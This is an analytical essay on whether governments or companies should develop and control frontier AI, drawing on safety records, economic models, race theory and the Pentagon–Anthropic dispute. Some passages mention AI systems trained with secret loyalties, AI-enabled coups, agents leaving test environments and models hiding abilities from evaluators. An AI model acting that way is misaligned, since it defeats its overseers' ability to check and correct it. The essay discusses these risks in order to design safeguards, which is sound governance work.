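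According to AI Frontiers, SL5 would be too expensive for any single company, and Thiergart thinks the industry and the government will have to work together to reach it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the original RAND study, proposes a national effort to do so. These proposals would use the government's knowledge of foreign hackers to protect models that companies still own. They make sense if companies are good at building models but poor at defending them against states, and the evidence fits this fairly well.

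### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Lockwood's objection that the government has no competitors holds for nuclear weapons. Private companies do develop secret hacking tools, and in 2015 a hacker stole those of the Italian firm Hacking Team. But neither companies nor governments disclose enough about such thefts for anyone to compare their records. Pollution allows a better comparison of public and private ownership, because both kinds of organization often do the same job under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) studied how 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals complied with the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and how 4,277 water utilities complied with the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It adjusted for features such as each facility's size or emissions, its past violations and the local population.

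| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean air violation in a year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Drinking water testing and reporting violations | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any punishment after a clean air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
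| A fine after a clean air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3 percent less likely | No |

The differences are consistent but small in absolute terms. A typical public water utility would commit one more health violation than a private one about every 50 years, and one more testing or reporting violation about every five or six years. When Konisky and Teodoro included all types of large air polluters, not just power plants and hospitals, the gap in clean air violations was no longer statistically significant.

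Konisky and Teodoro give two reasons. A private utility can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise rates or find the money. Public agencies also have less to fear from penalties. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is meant to protect, and regulators can't credibly threaten closure. The Environmental Protection Agency, they remark, could hardly put the Navy out of business. Public agencies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted it.

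Some of the gap may come from causes outside managers' control. Public hospitals and utilities often serve places that private companies avoid, and some utilities start with dirtier water. In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Earnhart and Jacobson found signs that such outside forces affect violations at publicly owned sewage plants. They also suggest that motives other than money may lead managers to respond more strongly to regulators' intervention. But Konisky and Teodoro found the largest difference among water utilities in missed tests and late reports, which depend mostly on management.

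A federal AI laboratory might be better funded than a town's water department, and its failures would attract more attention, but it would still be hard to punish. A regulator could fine OpenAI or take its model off the market, and OpenAI's owners would bear the loss. Fining a federal laboratory would move money from one public account to another, and a regulator who tried to close it might have to overcome opposition from a president who wanted it open.

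### Nuclear plants under new owners

The US nuclear power industry provides evidence on whether a stronger profit motive makes operators careless. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold power at market prices and kept any profit. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the safety of the sold reactors, before and after the sales, with that of reactors the utilities kept.

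Unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and worker radiation exposure all fell at the reactors that changed owners, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity. Hausman (2014), summarizing the research for the London School of Economics, suggests that a plant earns nothing while it is shut down, so owners who depend on market prices have a strong reason to prevent faults that would shut it down.

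Both the sellers and the buyers were private. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned utilities. Hausman's results therefore concern two kinds of private ownership and can't show how a public operator would have performed.

Even the finding about profit is uncertain. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The safest conclusion is that the sales did no measurable harm.

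Hausman also qualifies the findings in ways that matter for AI. The risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, so Hausman assumes that it rises and falls with minor incidents. Owners' liability is limited, which gives them too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. The commercial motive for caution also depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and AI companies currently have no regulator with clear powers of that kind. A reactor with a fault stops earning money, whereas an AI model with a dangerous ability may still sell.

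Public operators have had serious trouble with reactors too. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, shut down all of its reactors because of safety problems, and one of them didn't restart until 2007. The two worst nuclear power accidents happened at a state-run plant, Chernobyl, and a privately owned one, Fukushima.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle program shows that schedule pressure can endanger lives even at a government agency with no profits to make. NASA had promised Congress and its customers frequent, routine flights and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990, but it flew only nine in 1985. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the boosters' rubber seals. NASA managers challenged the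 advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Thiokol had a valuable contract to protect, so commercial pressure played some part in the decision to launch Challenger. But NASA's managers pressed for the launch without having a financial stake in it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one.

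NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or about one every 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 percent if the engineers' estimate was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was. The engineers knew roughly how dangerous the shuttle was, but the people who decided when to fly it didn't believe them.

After the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two and a half years, redesigned the boosters and created a new safety office. The same kind of failure happened again in 2003. A piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and engineers made three requests for images that might show the damage. Managers turned them down, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another seven astronauts. Investigators found that NASA had been under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February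 2004, and that managers had received a screensaver counting down to the date. They blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and found that its safety staff still lacked independence.

A president who wanted to beat China to a powerful AI system could create the same pressure. Feynman could compare NASA's estimates with a long history of rocket failures. There is no comparable history of AI catastrophes, so managers would find it even easier to prefer the lower estimate.

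### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is an equally clear case of a company under pressure. In 2011 Airbus was winning large orders for a new fuel-efficient plane, and Boeing responded by updating its old 737 instead of designing a replacement. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required that training.

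In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that without a fix the design might cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing 157.

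Commercial motives are better documented in Boeing's case than in OpenAI's accidents, because investigators obtained internal messages and contracts. But the government shares the blame, because the FAA had let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification. Boeing hadn't told the agency how powerful the software had become. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and gave the FAA more control over the employees who certify planes on its behalf.

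Comparing Boeing with NASA doesn't show that either public or private ownership is safer. At both organizations, people who knew about a weakness failed to persuade managers with a deadline, and it took a second disaster to show that neither organization had learned enough from its first. The bigger difference was outside control. NASA decided for itself whether the shuttle was safe enough to fly, whereas aviation authorities around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash and kept it grounded for at least 20 months in the United States. The crashes also cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

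American airlines, which are also private, had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. They operate under strict rules, and independent investigators examine every serious accident and publish their findings. This approach works only when accidents are small enough to survive and learn from.

### When should the state do the work itself?

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a company to do so. If a contract could cover everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could demand the same result from either operator. Ownership matters because contracts are incomplete, and the owner decides whatever they don't cover.

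In their model, a manager can look for ways to cut costs and for ways to improve quality. Let *e* be the effort spent on the first and *i* the effort spent on the second. The benefit to society, *B*, and the cost of the service, *C*, are

*B* = *B*₀ − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)

*C* = *C*₀ − *c*(*e*)

Here *B*₀ and *C*₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service in the contract, *c*(*e*) is the money that cost cutting saves, *b*(*e*) is the resulting damage to quality, and *β*(*i*) is the value of improvements. Effort costs the manager *e* + *i*.

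The manager adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. The conditions are as follows, where a prime denotes the gain or damage from one more unit of effort.

| | Cost cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 | *β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Private company | *c*′(*e*) = 1 | ½*β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Public manager | (*λ*/2)[*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 | (*λ*/2)*β*′(*i*) = 1 |

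The company can cut costs without asking anyone, so it keeps all the savings and ignores the damage to quality. It can't make the government pay for an improvement without a new agreement, and in the model they split the gain equally, which is where the ½ comes from. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The official who grants it cares about quality, so the manager must consider the damage. But the manager gets an even smaller reward, because the government could replace them and still use some of their ideas. The share of the gains that depends on keeping the manager is *λ*, between 0 and 1.

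The company therefore cuts costs too much, while the public manager does too little of everything. Which is worse depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants a frontier model tested for dangerous abilities. A contract can specify the number of tests and the date of the report, but not how hard the testers should look for something they don't expect. Effort *e* on cost cutting saves *c*(*e*) = 20√*e*, with all amounts in millions of dollars. For each dollar saved, the tests become less thorough, which does 80 cents of damage. Effort *i* on better testing methods is worth *β*(*i*) = 20√*i*, and *λ* is 0.8.

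After the company has put *e* units of effort into cutting costs, one more unit saves $10/√*e* million. The company stops when this falls to $1 million, at *e* = 100, having saved $200 million and done $160 million of damage. The public manager gets 40 percent of the difference between savings and damage, so they stop at *e* = 0.64.

| $ million | Best for society | Company | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
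| Effort on cost cutting | 4 | 100 | 0.64 |
| Money saved | 40 | 200 | 16 |
| Damage to quality | 32 | 160 | 12.8 |
| Effort on improvement | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| Value of improvements | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Net gain | 104 | 15 | 66.6 |

The public manager does much better here, mainly by not cutting corners. If each dollar saved did only 20 cents of damage, the company would do better, with a net gain of $135 million compared with the public manager's $105 million. The company would also do slightly better with the original damage if the same effort on improvement produced two and a half times as much value. Hart and colleagues likewise conclude that public provision is generally best when cost cutting does a lot of hidden damage and either innovation matters little or public employees have good reasons to innovate.

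"The Proper Scope of Government" makes a case for public provision of prisons and private production of weapons. Innovation in weapons is extremely valuable, and the government can limit the hidden damage from cost-cutting by requiring a missile to meet detailed performance standards. The paper assigns foreign policy to the state because nobody can describe in advance what diplomats will need to do.

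### Safety work that no contract can fully specify

Frontier AI resembles all three. Building more capable models depends on innovation, as weapons design does, and buyers can measure much of what a model can do. Some safety work is easy to specify in a contract, such as encrypting the weights or running a standard set of tests, but a contract can't list every warning sign in advance. Deciding whether to continue a test after a strange alert, as OpenAI's staff had to in June 2026, is closer to diplomacy than to building a missile.

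The model covers regulation as well as government purchases. Hart and colleagues note that rules for a private company work like an incomplete contract, since the company decides whatever the rules don't specify. If a law required 1,000 tests before release but didn't say which ones, the company could choose easy ones.

This supports public control over the parts of safety work that are hardest to specify, especially the decision to stop. It supports having the government build the models less strongly, because a public developer might innovate too slowly to reach a dangerous ability first. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a later revision of the theory, attributes public managers' weak incentives to the government's habit of covering their losses. If that is right, the problem would be severe at a public AI laboratory with a generous budget.

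The result also depends on the official in charge wanting what is best for society. In Hart and colleagues' account, a corrupt politician may privatize too much, because private buyers can pay larger bribes, and a politician who wants to reward public employees may privatize too little. The NASA case suggests that an official might also want speed. In the example, such an official might approve every shortcut or even demand more, and the public manager's caution would disappear.

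Evidence on prisons shows how a company can use gaps in a contract. The American Correctional Association has 463 standards for adult prisons, but its rule on physical force is mostly that guards should use it only when justified and as a last resort. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have counted injuries differently, and the state still judged all three to be very good.

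At an immigration detention center in New Jersey, a company called Esmor saved money by hiring former warehouse guards. Its contract allowed this, but Esmor broke the contract by giving them too little training. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The government had its own officers in the building, but Esmor had told its guards not to share information with them and had encouraged the government to reassign an officer who complained. Public inspectors at an AI company could be treated the same way unless the law let them question staff directly and gave the company no say in choosing the inspectors.

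## What would drive and restrain a government program?

A government laboratory would have no shareholders, but its officials could still have goals that conflict with safety. Many would want to beat China, and fear of a military rival can make people rush as much as hope of profit can.

A project can also continue after the fear behind it has gone. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they thought Germany was building an atomic bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. His colleagues did not stand to make a profit, but Rotblat later recalled that some were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers.

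### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

The best-known case for a national AI project is *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series Situational Awareness. Much of it is a forecast. He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, once officials realized that superintelligence could decide wars. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thought the companies would probably join as defense contractors or partners in a joint venture, so the government might never employ the researchers itself.

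Aschenbrenner first argues that a private company probably can't protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer already. These claims support government help with security, which RAND's work suggests companies could receive while still owning their models.

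His argument about command is closer to Sitaraman and Pascal's. He writes that nobody would let a chief executive control the nuclear arsenal, and that superintelligence would be at least as powerful. Courts, laws and soldiers' willingness to refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, but AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

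Aschenbrenner also expects a national project to be safer because competing companies might all race ahead, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of it to solve safety problems. But he imagines a hard case in which safety tests give ambiguous results and the project's leaders consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle this competently. Even competent officials would have a strong incentive to continue, because they would be blamed for losing to China.

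### The commission's proposal

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

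The commission proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders. Neither step would create a government laboratory, so company engineers would still be the first to encounter a dangerous model. The recommendation includes no safety tests, no power to stop a training run, and no evidence that China has a similar project. It would give the companies a national reason to hurry in addition to their commercial ones.

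### How rivalry affects caution

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a US government project to build superintelligence would provoke China. They point out that satellites could easily spot a huge computing site in the desert. Chinese leaders would fear American domination if the project succeeded and a global disaster if it failed, so they might sabotage it with cyberattacks or even bomb it. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter every country from trying to dominate the others through AI.

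China might feel equally threatened by a private American company close to superintelligence, so public ownership alone wouldn't create this danger. But a program that Congress had publicly dedicated to winning a race would make American intentions harder to deny. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

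Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in a race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control because losing to a rival seemed worse. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Compton and Robert Oppenheimer first discussed the problem in 1942, when they believed they were racing Germany, and not after Germany's defeat, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. This makes the story more encouraging about government programs than they suggest. However, the number comes from a 1959 magazine article, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later disputed the article's account.

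*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a government could rationally accept a much larger risk. Suppose American officials think that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control themselves, whether or not China can control it. Officials who care mainly about national survival would go ahead because 10 percent is less than 20, even with no profit motive and full knowledge of the danger. But if inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5 percent, the same officials would hold back.

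Katzke and Futerman think the assumptions behind a race are also reasons to avoid one. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army. If so, rivals would have reason to attack before the project was finished. Losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country too. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because China would keep up if its spies got in and would have more reason to attack if they didn't.

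They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In their example, read in the way that fits this definition, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when

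10*q* > 1 + *q*, which simplifies to *q* > 1/9.

The answer depends heavily on how officials value a victory. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, they would hold back only if they thought the rival more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, they would race whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman believe that winning would be worth little because of the dangers it would bring. Aschenbrenner, who expects a successful project to protect the free world, would value winning much more.

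Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But a moratorium would need inspections. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its program, which included the Sverdlovsk plant that leaked anthrax. It did so partly because officials mistakenly believed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty had no inspections that could have corrected them.

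### Fewer teams, more enmity

Armstrong and colleagues' race model helps show what merging the American developers would do. In the model, the leader's safest stable level of precautions is its lead divided by the enmity between the competitors, or Δ/*e*. The table applies this formula to teams whose capabilities are evenly spread and known to one another.

| Average chance of disaster | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
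|---|---|---|---|
| Five competing teams | 45% | 67% | 83% |
| Two competing teams | 23% | 42% | 67% |

Going from five teams to two makes a disaster much less likely if enmity stays the same. But if two national projects with an enmity of 1 replaced five companies with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would stay at about 67 percent. If the companies' enmity had been only 0.25, the change would raise the risk from 45 to 67 percent.

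Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, but it is plausibly higher between governments. An Anthropic executive may dislike OpenAI and still much prefer OpenAI's success to human extinction, while an American official might think a Chinese victory nearly as bad as a disaster. But a merged project could pool chips and researchers, which could increase its lead over China. In the model, it would be safer only if its lead grew by a larger factor than enmity did.

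### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon. In it, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth ordered officials to make the newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and to rank AI projects every month by speed and impact. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks".

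The strategy covers the military's use of AI, mostly models that companies have already trained and released. "Imperfect alignment" may therefore mean everyday errors rather than a model that resists human control. But if the same officials ran a frontier laboratory and applied the same rule, they would continue training after a doubtful safety test. Each of the strategy's main projects has a single accountable leader, which seems to be what Sitaraman and Pascal want, but these leaders must answer for delays.

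The administration later became more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives from June that give the government more of a custodial role over advanced AI, although both still seek faster adoption. Executive policy on AI can therefore change within months, in either direction.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts, which conflicted with both prohibitions.

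On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democracy. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either, but that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

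Anthropic refused on 26 February, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled one designation unlawful and found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the restrictions on Claude and the contract dispute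 could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own restrictions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

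### When the developer is also the user

Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI, since OpenAI was willing to supply it. But because of the refusal, the public learned what the Pentagon wanted permission to do, and judges could examine officials' motives. If a government laboratory had built Claude, the Pentagon could have obtained it through an internal order. The laboratory's director might have objected in private, but the president could probably have dismissed the director, and there would have been no contract to dispute in court.

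The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters chose the president, not Amodei, and a company that can veto lawful military operations has political power that nobody gave it. A chief executive with different views could use the same veto to demand more surveillance or to favor one side in a war.

"Any lawful use" is a weak limit because the government decides much of what is lawful. The Pentagon's rule that people must exercise appropriate judgment over autonomous weapons is its own policy, which it can change without asking Congress. Federal agencies can also buy some commercial data about Americans, including their movements, without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to search that data for patterns. Congress could settle both questions by statute. Until it does, a private supplier's terms are one of the few restrictions that officials can't change on their own.

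### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a more extreme abuse, using AI to seize power. Anyone who attempts this today needs many soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. If AI could do those jobs, a leader would need far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues describe how a head of state could deploy AI systems that obey only that leader, or a developer could train secret loyalties into systems the government then relies on. A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or design weapons.

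A centralized government project would make several of these dangers worse. One group of officials would control both the most capable AI and the armed forces, and no other developer would have a comparable system to detect or resist a plot. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralizing development unless other risks require it, and to protect any central project against coups from the start. Their scenarios depend on AI that can replace much of a country's military and civil service, which no system can do so far.

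*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, compares one project with several. It finds the effect on racing unclear, because a merger would end competition among Western developers but might make China race harder. It also finds the effect on security unclear, because a single project could get better protection but would attract more determined spies. Forethought is more confident that one project would concentrate power, and on balance it opposes a merger. That conclusion depends on a judgment about which effects matter most, and someone who thinks a reckless race is the most likely cause of extinction could reasonably disagree.

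Private development doesn't remove the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a leading AI company could become more powerful than a state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability. But if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months would become a much larger lead in capability. If research went ten times faster, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Rivals and the government might then have no system able to protect them from the leader's AI.

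Such a company could sell the government AI that secretly obeyed its chief executive, or keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons. Hadshar has a similar worry. She and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, discussed a scenario in which the executives of one AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

Cotra's argument supports public authority over AI companies, but she doesn't propose that the government take them over. She is interested in two rules. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to prevent anyone from secretly changing this. A third party would have to check that companies complied.

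The first rule would spread power but could also spread danger. It might have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos in April 2026, before the maintainers of critical software had fixed the flaws the model had found. The second rule would be useful in a government laboratory too, because a model that refused illegal orders could replace some of the protection that soldiers provide when they disobey such orders. But someone would still have to decide what the model should treat as law.

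Cotra's company and a national project would both be dangerous because nobody else would have AI good enough to resist them. But a company has no army, and the government could send troops to its data centers, at least until the company had better weapons. A president who controlled the leading AI would already command the troops, but would face checks from courts, elections and Congress that companies don't.

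### Bostrom's shareholders and Thierer's objections

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped create the race model, proposes a way to spread control without a state project. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. He compares this with a Manhattan Project and with international bodies, and considers it imperfect but realistic, particularly if AGI arrives soon.

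Wider ownership could lower enmity in the race model. If Chinese investors and pension funds owned part of the leading American company, they would share in its success. But this assumes they would trust the American government to let them keep their shares. Foreign ownership also conflicts with Sitaraman and Pascal's plan, which would restrict it in AI companies.

Anthropic's stock market listing showed that investors can buy a share of a company's future profits without gaining much control. Bostrom's model would spread power as well as wealth only if it gave ordinary shareholders stronger voting rights. Even then, poor people would have few votes, and many shareholders might vote for faster development.

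Adam Thierer rejects government control more completely in a 2026 R Street Institute essay. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that strict worldwide control of AI would require intrusive surveillance, that rival countries would ignore it, and that an authority strong enough to enforce it could itself threaten freedom. He prefers flexible rules for specific harms.

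The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports his distrust of officials, at least if Judge Lin's account of their motives is right. His objections are stronger against a monopoly than against a public option that competes with private developers. They also leave someone who takes existential risk seriously without a way to stop a dangerous training run before it causes harm. Rules for specific harms work best after something has gone wrong, and competition between companies doesn't slow a race.

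### Safeguards for a central project

A central project could include checks on its own officials. Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 proposals for such checks include an expert board that could reject a training run. The table separates what a president could do alone from what would require a law.

| Safeguard | What a president could order | What only Congress could do |
|---|---|---|
| Board with binding authority | Create a board and tell the project to obey it | Give the board powers that no later order could remove |
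| Pause rules | Require staff to stop after certain warnings | Forbid spending on a run until the board approves it |
| Internal audit | Appoint auditors who report to the project's head | Create an inspector general who must also report to Congress |
| Limits on use | Adopt policies on surveillance and weapons | Ban particular uses and let injured people sue |
| Control over leaders | Choose experienced people | Make senior posts subject to Senate confirmation |

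The measures in the middle column could start sooner, but officials could abolish or waive them when they were most needed. A president who created a board by executive order could abolish it as soon as it rejected an important run. A Barrier Removal Board like the Pentagon's could waive a pause rule that existed only as policy.

Pause rules should specify in advance which warnings trigger a pause, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a model hiding its abilities from evaluators. Pausing should also be the default, as in OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause after the most serious alerts unless they can quickly confirm a false alarm. A government project could go further and require the board's approval before any restart, so that a tired or frightened official couldn't resume the run alone.

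The independence of a board's members matters more than their number. Suppose any one of three members can block a reckless run, and each has a 30 percent chance of recognizing it and voting against it. If they judge separately, they have a 66 percent chance of stopping the run. If all three follow the same appointee's lead, the chance drops to 30 percent. Congress could make the board somewhat more independent by having different institutions choose its members and by giving it its own technical staff and access to the project's original records.

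An internal audit team can check whether anyone has ignored the pause rules, deleted an agent's logs or trained a hidden loyalty into a model. Auditors who report only to the project's head can't do much if the head is responsible for the violation. Congress would have to give auditors the right to take their findings to a committee.

Congress's control over money may be its strongest tool. In the early 2010s it barred the Pentagon from spending money to move Guantánamo detainees to the United States. President Obama wanted to close the prison but never brought the detainees to the mainland. A requirement to notify Congress worked less well. In 2014 the administration exchanged five detainees for an American soldier without giving the required 30 days' notice, and the Government Accountability Office later found that the Pentagon had broken the law. A ban on paying for unapproved AI training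 runs would probably work better than a requirement to report them.

Aschenbrenner thinks Congress should know more about an AI project than it did about the Manhattan Project, and suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials. A project that cost trillions of dollars would be much harder to hide. Congress would have its best chance to impose conditions before it approved the first large payment, because once the project was under way, officials could tell members that any new restriction would help China.

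## Could public employees do the work, or get early access instead?

These safeguards would matter only if a government laboratory could find people able to build a frontier model. Sitaraman and Pascal expect "public sector AI developers" to encounter dangerous models first, but nearly everyone with the right experience works for a company. The government could hire these people, pay a contractor to employ them, or leave them at their companies and send officials to monitor their work.

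### Pay and recruitment

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, has a maximum salary of $197,200 in 2026. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, and Meta reportedly offered a few star researchers more than $100 million over several years. Agencies can pay some specialists above the General Schedule maximum, but nowhere near these amounts.

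Lockwood points out that competitive salaries would exceed the president's $400,000 and asks how the government could justify them. This problem is more political than financial. Paying 1,000 specialists $1.5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, probably less than one large training run. Congress has freed some public bodies from federal pay scales. The Tennessee Valley Authority sets its own salaries and has paid its chief executive about $10 million a year, though its money comes from selling electricity, not from taxes.

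Lockwood's main objection is that money alone won't recruit experts. "You can't just go to Walmart and buy AI expertise", he writes. He thinks experts also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, and he describes government as slow, run by consensus and bad at dealing with poor performers. This is one person's experience, but he has worked both inside and outside government.

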